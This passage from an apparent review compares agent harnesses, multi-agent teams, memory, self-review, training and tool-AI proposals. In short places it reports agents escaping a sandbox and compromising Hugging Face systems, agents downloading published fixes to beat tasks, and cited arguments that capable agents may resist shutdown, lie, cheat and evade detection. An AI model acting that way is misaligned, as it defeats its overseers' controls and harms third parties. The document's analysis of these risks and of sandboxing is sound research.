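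A single run can misleadingly suggest that the choice of harness matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. When Liu and Han repeated everything, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Some effects were real but specific to one model. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because of a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the run. This happened in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

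Costs differed more than success did. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved. But a short opening prompt doesn't guarantee a low cost, because the model may take more steps. In the versions that Liu and Han tested, the opening prompt was 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, but the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If every step added 1,000 tokens to the history and nothing shortened it, the formula given earlier would put the total tokens sent at 7.1 million for Claude Code and 10.0 million for mini-SWE-agent.

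*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) finds an even wider gap in token costs, which differed by a factor of 40 between harnesses, while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common belief that a model does best in its own maker's harness. The comparison used 80 private programming tasks and a neutral harness called deepagents:

| Model | Maker's harness | Neutral harness | Difference | 95% interval |
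|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

These results provide no evidence of an advantage for either side, but they don't rule out a useful one, because the interval for Opus 4.8 easily includes a gain as large as Freehand's.

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) went beyond programming and tested models on 100 everyday jobs for a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. They report 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. Across the 18 models that ran in every harness, the average success rate varied by only 2.5 points between harnesses, from 42.2% to 44.7%.

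Individual models varied more than that average suggests. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.3 points. Each model made 900 attempts per harness, so if attempts were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of about four points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses. The harness therefore seems to matter for many models, but the best one differs from model to model, so the gains largely cancel out in the average. All five OpenAI models, for example, scored lowest in Claude Code.

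Overall, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness, with a median gap of 47.9 points between the best and worst model in the same harness. Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. Koc and colleagues caution that picking those five by score makes the models look more alike. Still, someone choosing among the best models may gain as much from comparing harnesses as from comparing models.

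### Where large effects come from

People who hold the opposite view often cite two benchmarks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) connects general-purpose agents to SWE-bench tasks and gives them the same prompts and budgets. It tests seven harnesses with three models and concludes that success and cost vary substantially between harnesses. According to *Doc2Harness* (2026), the headline result of *Claw-SWE-Bench* is that the choice of harness shifts scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4 from the choice of model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests harnesses on realistic workflows, with partial credit and strict safety checks. Liu and Han cite a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst of its six harnesses over the same set of models.

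Both gaps are far larger than ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points. But part of the gap in Claw-SWE-Bench may come from the *adapter* rather than from how well each harness guides a model. An adapter is code that gives a general-purpose agent the task and collects its answer in the form the benchmark expects. If the adapter doesn't collect a correct repair, the agent gets no credit for it. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, a 54-point difference that is twice the reported effect of changing harnesses.

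The harness can also matter a great deal when space in the context window is short. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model's context to 20,480 tokens, about a fiftieth of what Anthropic's current models can hold. One version of the harness kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first, and the same change helped three other models without further tuning.

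Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found the same pattern when they kept the loop fixed and varied the rest of the harness. Managing the context helped more as the window got smaller, mostly because it stopped runs from overflowing. This lets a run continue without necessarily improving the model's choice of steps.

A third source of large effects is the fit between a harness and a particular model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method that builds harnesses for security work from records of practice runs. A harness built for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 points, and one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised it by 24.5 points. But the Muse-Glimmer harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The paper attributes the gain to general repair procedures in the harness that the weaker model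 lacked.

*MultiVerse* (2026) shows how averaging can hide such effects. Over twelve models, four harnesses made for end users did no better on average than a bare one (a mean difference of −0.05 points). But one of them, OpenClaw, improved Claude Sonnet 5's success on one type of task by an average of 13.7 points over three runs (16, 9 and 16).

The surrounding software can also change how models rank. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beats GPT on difficult command-line tasks in the OpenHands harness but loses in three others, by as much as 30 points in Pi. GPT never gets its highest score in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. Training may explain some of these differences. Liu and Han cite evidence that models trained on runs from one harness can lose up to 29 points in another.

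The harness can greatly affect how well even the strongest models perform. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that on this benchmark, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, the model scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the neutral one. The gap alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's harness gave the model more guidance or more freedom, since a neutral harness can also impose restrictions.

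A better harness is likely to have only a small effect when an agent has little room to improve. On Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93–95% of the tasks that it completed in all three harnesses, so a better harness could hardly have added Freehand's 5.1 points. On the 45 hard tasks, 5.1 points is about two tasks, which is less than the ordinary variation between runs. Freehand's advantage came from benchmarks with more room for improvement. Both results can therefore be right, at least until someone runs Freehand on Liu and Han's tasks, or their three harnesses on Freehand's benchmarks with the same number of repeats.

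### Does the bitter lesson apply to harnesses?

Zeng and colleagues explain their results with the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, until general methods that used more computation overtook those systems. Chess programs were one of his examples.

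The equivalent claim for harnesses is that hand-written guidance helps a weak model but eventually gets in the way of a strong one. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) suggests this could happen as companies train models to do what a harness used to do for them, which lets engineers delete that part of the harness.

Fan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for a version of this claim, because they changed one component at a time. Across four models, planning improved accuracy for weaker models but barely changed it for stronger ones. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using a shell, while models that were good at it could work with the shell alone at much lower cost.

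This supports the idea that models stop needing some kinds of help as they improve, but it doesn't show that the help starts to limit them. Planning still saved money for the stronger models. A component that no longer improves accuracy can be worth keeping if it shortens runs.

Other evidence fits the bitter lesson less well. If it were a general rule, harnesses with a lot of built-in guidance should do relatively worse as models get stronger. The ShellBench scores allow a rough check. These are average success rates for the five strongest and the five weakest of the 18 models that ran in every harness:

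| | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest models | 60.8 | 63.3 | 61.0 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Five weakest models | 26.5 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 21.5 |

Claude Code fits the prediction, since it ranked first with the weakest models and last with the strongest. But three of the five strongest models come from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code regardless of their strength. According to Faisal's figures, Codex starts with even more built-in text than Claude Code, yet it ranked last with the weakest models and second with the strongest. *Finding the Right Fit* describes Pi as having little scaffolding, yet Pi ranked second with the weakest models and fourth with the strongest.

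Liu and Han's results don't fit the prediction either. On their larger set of tasks, the weakest model did 1.8 points better in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 2.0 points worse. These differences are small, but a strong general trend towards lighter harnesses should have produced the opposite pattern.

One reply is that a small harness can still make important decisions. mini-SWE-agent has one tool and a short prompt, but it keeps the entire history and ends the run when the context window overflows. Freehand lets the model manage the history. The bitter lesson may therefore apply to the number of decisions a harness makes, even if it doesn't apply to the length of the prompt or the number of tools. The main evidence for this version of the lesson comes from Zeng and colleagues, whose comparisons change several decisions at once. Removing Freehand's features one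 at a time, with models of different strengths, would be a better test.

It would also help to test the same harnesses over several generations of models. Zeng and colleagues compare stronger and weaker models available at about the same time, and these can differ in size, training and familiarity with a particular harness. There is some evidence on whether newer harnesses help the same model. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness did not significantly improve a fixed model's performance but nearly doubled its token use. In their own test, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks when run with a year-old release of Claude Code.

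Long projects may still need structure from the surrounding software after short tasks no longer do. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running apps* (March 2026), an engineer trying to get Claude to build complete applications on its own reports that earlier work on prompts and harnesses had raised Claude's performance well above the baseline. Models have improved a lot since then, so the same structure may now add less.

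Even if a harness no longer includes advice on how to work, it still has to supply information and tools that training can't replace. However capable a model becomes, it needs something like Freehand's meter and shell to track what a run has cost and to read files.

### Permissions and limits

A harness also restricts what an agent may do. Shaket (2026) argues in *Agent harness engineering* that capabilities are moving into the model, while permissions, sandboxing (isolating a program from the rest of a computer or network) and policy have to stay in the surrounding infrastructure. The article recalls that in July, highly capable agents under evaluation at a leading lab escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Better reasoning made the sandbox more necessary because it enabled the agents to find a way out.

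VibeTested reports that Freehand's documentation warns users that Freehand has no sandbox or approval prompts. Commands run with the user's permissions, so the documentation recommends using a container or virtual machine for untrusted code. This precaution is still necessary even with a high benchmark score.

ShellBench shows that an agent can do the job correctly and still do something it shouldn't. Of 40,871 attempts that met every correctness requirement, 4,560 (11.2%) failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email. Checking only for correctness would have missed all of these failures. The figures count broken requirements, not actual harm, and some of the failures were omissions.

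Approval rules are worth keeping, but they need care because they are hard to write well. Many harnesses run harmless commands immediately and ask the user about the rest. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that the two are hard to tell apart because a command that seems only to read a file can contain another command, or use a configuration file that starts a different program. The software can approve a command safely only if it reads the command exactly as the shell will, but to refuse dangerous commands reliably it has to catch anything that might be harmful, even when it can't be certain. A single reading can't meet both requirements, so one option is to use a strict reading for approvals and a broader one for refusals, which means asking the user more questions. The harness in the paper doesn't yet meet the paper's rule for approvals in every case.

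Several decisions can be divided between the model and the software. Alfred and Bob let the model choose its timeouts but set a maximum of 300 seconds. A developer could treat the rest of Freehand's freedoms in the same way:

| Decision | What the model could choose | What the software could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A timeout for each command | A maximum timeout |
| Money | How to spend the budget, using a meter | A cap that ends the run |
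| History | What to keep in the context window | A complete log that the agent can't change |
| Commands | Which command to run | A sandbox, and approval for risky actions |

A meter helps a model that is trying to economize, while a cap limits spending even if the model ignores the meter or gets stuck in a loop.

Some limits also keep agents from defeating the purpose of the task. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model itself. A stronger model could probably have found the repairs at least as easily.

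## Whether more agents, memory, self-review and training improve results

Some developers simplify an agent's harness, as Freehand does. Others run several agents on one task, save notes from earlier tasks, have the model review its own work, or train the model on complete runs. These additions all cost money, and so does the simplest alternative, running one plain agent more than once.

The value of extra attempts depends on whether you can tell which ones succeeded. With a good test, you can find a correct program if any attempt produced one. Without a test, the usual substitute is a majority vote. On a yes-or-no question, a vote of three raises a 60% success rate to 65% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%. Extra attempts also don't help with tasks that an agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's longer tasks. A feature is therefore worth adding if it improves results more than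 repeated attempts do for the same cost, or if it lets the agent complete tasks that repeated attempts can't.

### Several agents

In the most common arrangement, a lead agent splits up the task and starts subagents. Each subagent has its own context window, so it can read dozens of web pages and send back a paragraph. The subagents also work at the same time. The drawback is that each subagent receives only the context the lead includes in its instructions, and the lead gets back only what the subagents report.

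Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most thorough controlled test. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs together without a vote or a check.
- Centralized agents work for a coordinator, which assigns the work and checks it over several rounds.
- Decentralized agents debate as equals until they agree.
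- Hybrid teams have a coordinator, but the agents can also message one another.

The experiment covered nine models and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every system had the same prompts, tools and limit on total rounds of reasoning, so a single agent could work for longer than any one member of a team. The table gives average success rates in percent and leaves out the hybrid teams.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
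|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office jobs | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing bugs | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | – |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Teams of agents did much better than single agents on financial analysis, because one agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news about it. They did much worse in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall, which was the only work needed. Across all the tests and team designs, using a team lowered performance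 by an average of 0.3%.

The independent agents are the closest this experiment comes to repeated attempts. On financial analysis, they achieved about 70% of the centralized team's gain without exchanging a message, so most of the benefit there seems to have come from searching more widely, and less from coordination. On four of the other five tests, independent agents did worse than a single agent. This doesn't show that repeated attempts are useless, because nothing in the set-up chose between conflicting answers and each agent had a shorter run.

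Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, although a decentralized team made a small gain on office jobs despite this threshold. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, but it picked the best design for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it. If the threshold is roughly right, fewer tasks of this size will need teams as language models improve. The language models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already old. By the paper's estimate, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

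Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much larger gain from a system built for research questions. Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed.

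Anthropic concludes that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens", citing its finding that the number of tokens used explains 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The team's 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of that gain was due to tokens. It still raises the question of what one agent could do with the same token budget. In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly as many as four single agents. If a single agent succeeded 40% of the time, for example, a team that did 90.2% better would succeed 76% of the time, while four independent attempts by single agents would include a correct answer 87% of the time. However, the user would have to recognize the correct answer, which is hard with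 research questions, and all four attempts may fail if the question is too big for one agent.

In September 2026, dozens of agents and a researcher produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens by Anthropic's estimate. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, the largest team so far, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours with a third of the tokens and no researcher directing the work. One agent led the team. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and each submitted proofs to a common store, where a program checked them.

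The two runs differ in too many ways to show what the extra agents contributed. The second team had a newer model, 47 lemmas already proved in the first run and a list of 59 intermediate results to aim for, so much of the problem had already been divided up. But the extra agents clearly made the work faster. They wrote two billion tokens, or two million per agent, and one agent writing at the same pace would have needed more than three years. At the list price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the output alone would cost about $80,000.

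Formal proof suits a team unusually well because agents can prove separate statements at the same time and a computer can check each one. But Martin reports that early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Agents building ordinary applications seem to reach their limit at a much smaller team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and that in larger teams coordination used more tokens than it saved. The paper's figure measures token use, not the quality of the applications.

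How the agents relate to one another may also matter. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with their own goals. Equals can still work well together on a single task. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, decentralized teams nearly matched centralized ones on financial analysis and did better on web searches and office tasks.

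### Memory across tasks

An agent normally starts each task with no record of previous ones. Persistent memory stores notes outside the context window, where later runs can search them, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Managing the history of a single long run is mostly a way to save money. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) frequently replaced the history with a short summary, and models lost little or no accuracy. For three large open models, they estimate that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

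*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested memory across tasks with a simple game. The agent moves a small window over a hidden handwritten digit until it is ready to name the digit. The harder level has two digits side by side. Some agents also got a harness that let them write files and run code, and some of those could keep notes from one game to the next. The table gives the percentage of 100 games that each agent got right. GPT-5.6 Terra's results are for the one-digit level.

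| Set-up | Gemini 3.7 Flash, one digit | Gemini 3.7 Flash, two digits | Steps per two-digit game | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 75 | 47 | 28 | 30 |
| Harness with tools | 88 | 63 | 41 | 31 |
| Tools and memory | 85 | 62 | 52 | 32 |
| Tools, memory and feedback on answers | 86 | 63 | 64 | 28 |

The tools helped Gemini a great deal. Without being told to, it wrote programs that stitched the glimpses into one picture. Adding memory then made no measurable difference to its accuracy, since gaps of two or three points could be chance over 100 games. Gemini probably had little left to learn, because it already used the stitching method in every two-digit game without any notes. Memory did make the two-digit games longer.

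GPT-5.6 Terra had the opposite problem. It worked out and saved a similar method but used it in only about 2% of games.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, report a more favourable result from Craftax, a long survival game. They compared a basic harness, which kept the conversation history, with one that kept a compact record of plans, landmarks and recent actions. As GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort increased, its score levelled off near 11% of the maximum with the basic harness but rose to 15.8% with the second. The second harness also gave the model written advice about each part of the game, so memory may not explain the difference. Each average comes from only five games, and the memory lasted for only one game. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored higher with the basic harness.

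Memory clearly helps when it contains something the agent can't work out again. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent handled 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, four times each. It could always search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent's average success rate was 1.6 times its rate without memory when it could save lessons after learning whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

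Both versions made four attempts at each request, so this comparison is close to the one with repeated attempts. Without memory, the agent failed all four attempts at 84 of the 97 requests. With corrections, it solved 22 of those 84 at least once. Some of the 22 might have been luck, and the memory version also needed an extra model call after each conversation to write its notes. More importantly, the requests were repeated, so an agent with corrections could partly look up the answer. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Their result is most relevant to businesses that repeatedly see nearly the same cases and already have staff who correct the mistakes.

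The simulated student in Li and colleagues' tests of JAZ needed memory for a similar reason, since rerunning an agent without memory wouldn't recover what a lecturer had said hundreds of tasks earlier. In the digit game, the agent could already see everything it needed.

### Self-review

A developer can add self-review with one more prompt that asks the model to find and fix any mistakes in its answer. Reflexion, introduced in 2023, made this popular. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and that account goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Reflexion reported that its method solved 91% of the HumanEval programming problems with GPT-4, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. But in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, it didn't significantly beat simple retries.

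Reflexion also relied on signals such as test results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) tested self-review without such signals. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after reviewing its answers once and 89.0% after reviewing them twice.

A little algebra shows why a good model can get worse this way. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the review, f the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it breaks a right one. Then

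```
accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f
review helps only if    f/b > a/(1 − a)
```

To improve accuracy, a review must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one if the model starts at 95.5% accuracy, but only more likely to fix than to break if it starts at 50%. The review is much less likely to break a right answer when the model changes answers in response to a failing test, because the test gives it a reason for the change.

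Having several copies of a model criticize one another doesn't avoid the problem. The cleanest comparison in this area is from the same 2023 paper, which tested debate against a simple vote among repeated attempts, using GPT-3.5 and nine responses per problem for each method. Debate got 83.0% right and the vote got 88.2%.

Newer tests give a more mixed picture. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, added two kinds of review to teams of agents. In one, the team's own model reviewed the record of the work. In the other, a small separate model did so, after reinforcement learning on successful and failed runs. These are average scores on six tests of programming, data analysis, science and competition mathematics:

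| Model | One agent | Team | Team with self-review | Team with separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 21.6 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.0 | 44.6 | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.8 | 48.1 | 47.2 | 58.8 |

On average, self-review helped the two weaker models and slightly hurt the strongest, but its effect varied widely between tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the data analysis score from 10.5% to 29.3% but cut the number of correct answers on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 12 out of 30 to 5. Using a separate reviewer gave the highest average with all three models. Ye and colleagues argue that a model reviewing itself tends to repeat the assumptions behind its mistake, while a reviewer with different training is more likely to notice the mistake.

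All of these models are old, and reasoning models now learn to check their work before they answer, which probably makes a separate review prompt less useful. But this hasn't made models reliable at correcting their earlier mistakes. In the digit game, Toh and colleagues looked at 17 cases in which Gemini 3.7 Flash had written down the wrong digit partway through. It kept the wrong digit in its final answer in 15 of them, even though it still had access to the picture.

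For most agents, the best way to review work is to get new information by running a test, reopening the page or asking a differently trained model. If none of those is possible and the answers are short enough to compare, taking a vote among several answers is the safer choice.

### Training on whole runs

Training is the only one of these additions that changes the model's parameters. The method DeepSeek used to train R1 also works for agents. Software scores the outcome of each complete run instead of a single answer, and training reinforces everything the model wrote in the runs that scored higher, including its choices of tools. Training doesn't reinforce the tool results, because the model didn't write them.

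A group of runs teaches the model something only if some succeed and others fail. If each run succeeds with probability s, and runs are independent, the chance that a group of n is useful is

```
1 − s^n − (1 − s)^n
```

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure if the agent solves the task half the time, but only a 15% chance if it solves the task 2% of the time and a 34% chance if it solves it 95% of the time. Training on whole runs therefore works best on tasks the agent already solves sometimes.

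Training a model on some tasks can also improve its performance on others. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 102,000 episodes of 100 simple games. It got better at new versions of the games and scored 63.5% on a separate set of reasoning puzzles, higher than the original model and copies trained on mathematics or code. But training is easy to get wrong. In one version of the game Snake, making each update five times as large raised the final score from 0.59 to 0.90, but doubling that larger size made the scores collapse towards zero.

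Developers usually keep the harness fixed during training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) changed it as the model learned. They started with a 9-billion-parameter model in a minimal harness. During training, a stronger model checked the records of the smaller model's runs for repeated problems and wrote new tools or automatic reminders. The developers' software kept a change if it raised either the success rate or the share of runs useful for training, and lowered neither. Another model wrote advice for individual training tasks, but the agent did not receive this advice when tested.

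| What changed | Average success on three sets of bug-fixing tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 31.1 |
| Model only, with twice as many training runs | 35.3 |
| Model only, in the OpenHands harness | 39.0 |
| Model, with advice | 38.3 |
| Model, with advice and tools designed before training | 41.7 |
| Model, with advice and tools revised during training | 44.9 |

Doubling the number of training runs didn't make up for keeping the harness fixed. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the full method needed extra runs to test each new tool and many calls to the stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gain may come from Sol's knowledge of how to fix software, passed on as tools. The training produced a model and harness that worked well together, and the model's success rate fell by up to 7.7 points when Tang and colleagues removed the new tools.

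As training went on, the model ran fewer tests before submitting its work, despite self-review and reminders. One of the new tools was the stronger model's modified version of the submission tool, which automatically ran the related tests and reported any failures.

The kind of advice mattered too. Hints that nearly gave away the answer produced more successes during training, but the resulting model averaged only 32.7% when tested without them, less than with ordinary training. The hints had reduced its need to find the faulty code itself, so it got less practice. Explanations of why a type of repair works gave the 38.3% in the table.

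Two independent attempts by the untrained model would include a correct repair 53% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the trained agent. But someone would have to identify the correct repair without the benchmark's hidden tests, and the second attempt adds to the cost of every task. Training costs a lot, but only once, and it improves every later run, so it suits companies that will use the agent many thousands of times.

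### Automated design

A model can also search for a better agent design while its own parameters stay fixed. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS, 2024), one model writes the code for a new agent, tests it and adds it to an archive, which the model uses when writing the next agent. AFlow (2024) searches a tree of possible workflows, changing the more promising ones step by step. Its reported average improvement over earlier methods was 5.7%. AFlow usually finds a fixed workflow, so its success is not evidence for giving the model control while it works.

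Newer searches cover the whole harness. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets software change six parts of it, including the tools, context, memory and order of model calls. The software runs each version on practice tasks, records why runs failed and uses those records to choose the next change. When a new task arrives, it adjusts the harness again using records of similar tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the resulting harness succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of the four existing harnesses tested. Some of those harnesses are products that couldn't run in exactly the same conditions, so the 8-point gap isn't purely an effect of design. The learned harness also improved results on some other sets of tasks, but not all.

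Searches like these can easily make a design look better than it is. Suppose a search tries 20 designs on 50 practice tasks, and every design has a true success rate of 70%. The best one will typically score about 82% by luck alone. Only a test on new tasks can show whether it is better than the others. A search is also unlikely to be worthwhile for one small job, because the same number of runs could be used to attempt the tasks repeatedly.

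For a frequent job, an automated search for a design can save money even if accuracy stays the same. Kim and colleagues cite a method that chooses a design for each question and performs about as well as other systems at 6–45% of their cost. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' experiment, in which a strong model rewrote hand-built workflows and sometimes replaced language model calls with ordinary code.

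### Effects and costs

The table lists the main results. Percentages are success rates before and after the addition unless otherwise noted. The rows come from different models and tests, so effect sizes can't be compared directly across rows.

| Addition | Type of task | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a coordinator | Financial analysis, which divides easily | 34.9% → 63.1% | About 3.9 times the tokens for equal performance, averaged over all tests |
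| Team with a coordinator | Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last | 56.8% → 28.2% | As above |
| Lead agent with subagents | Broad web research | Score 90.2% higher | Nearly 4 times the tokens of one agent |
| 1,000 agents | A formal proof with 59 milestones supplied | 28.7 hours, against 11 days for a smaller team with an older model | About 2 billion output tokens |
| Memory of methods | Two-digit game the agent can already work out | 63% → 62% | 28% more steps |
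| Memory of corrections | Repeated bank requests | 2.6 times the success rate | Someone has to supply corrections, plus one review per conversation |
| Self-review without feedback | School arithmetic | 95.5% → 89.0% after two reviews | Five model calls instead of one |
| Separately trained reviewer | Mixed problems, added to a team using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average score 48.1 → 58.8 | Training and running a second model |
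| Training the model alone | Fixing bugs | 31.1% → 35.3% | Many practice runs, paid for once |
| Training the model and revising its harness | Fixing bugs | 31.1% → 44.9% | Half as many training runs, plus tool tests and calls to stronger models |
| Automated harness design | Command-line work | 80.6%, against 72.2% for the best existing harness | A search on practice tasks before use |

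## Proposals to build powerful AI that does not act as an agent

Developers usually choose between an agent and a workflow by comparing accuracy, cost and effort. Some researchers think that for very capable AI the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous each option is. They want AI that can help with hard problems without being an agent, or while being an agent only in a limited sense.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capable enough agent might resist shutdown even if its goal is harmless, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains resources. Developers may also give a model goals by accident, because it first learns to imitate text by people, who sometimes lie and who want to survive, and then learns to produce answers that people reward. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying,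 cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) cites recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in this way, so developers could keep the intelligence and leave out or limit the other two.

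### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligent AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI use the data they have to calculate which action would maximize some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the result in an easily understood form, including the action's likely results and other actions that scored well.

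*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps. Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, but it only displays them, and the driver can ask for another route or ignore them all. He thought that nearly all software worked like this or easily could. For example, IBM's Watson, which had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with a score for each.

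A person's veto is useful only if the person understands the plan. *Tools versus agents* imagines someone asking an AI to prevent human suffering and receiving two plans: killing everyone, and curing all diseases. Anyone can choose correctly between those, but judging a plan with thousands of steps from a short summary is much harder, especially if the AI's training rewarded summaries that people found convincing.

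Karnofsky distinguished tools from *oracles*, question-answering AIs that have their own goals and that people try to confine. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute didn't accept that tools were a separate category. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* treats a tool AI as an oracle that makes plans.

Tool AI in Karnofsky's sense is now common. A chatbot that suggests a repair and leaves the user to make it is a tool, and a coding agent that asks before every command comes close. But people also let agents run for hours without reading each step, so it is no longer true that nearly all software works as a tool.

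### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether general intelligence has to come from a single agent. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general intelligence comes from a large collection of systems that each do particular jobs. These jobs can include AI research, so the collection can improve itself without any one system rewriting its own code.

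*AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. To design a new chip, for example, one service might generate layouts, another simulate them and a third check for faults, while people decide which layout to manufacture. None of these services has to pursue the success of the whole project.

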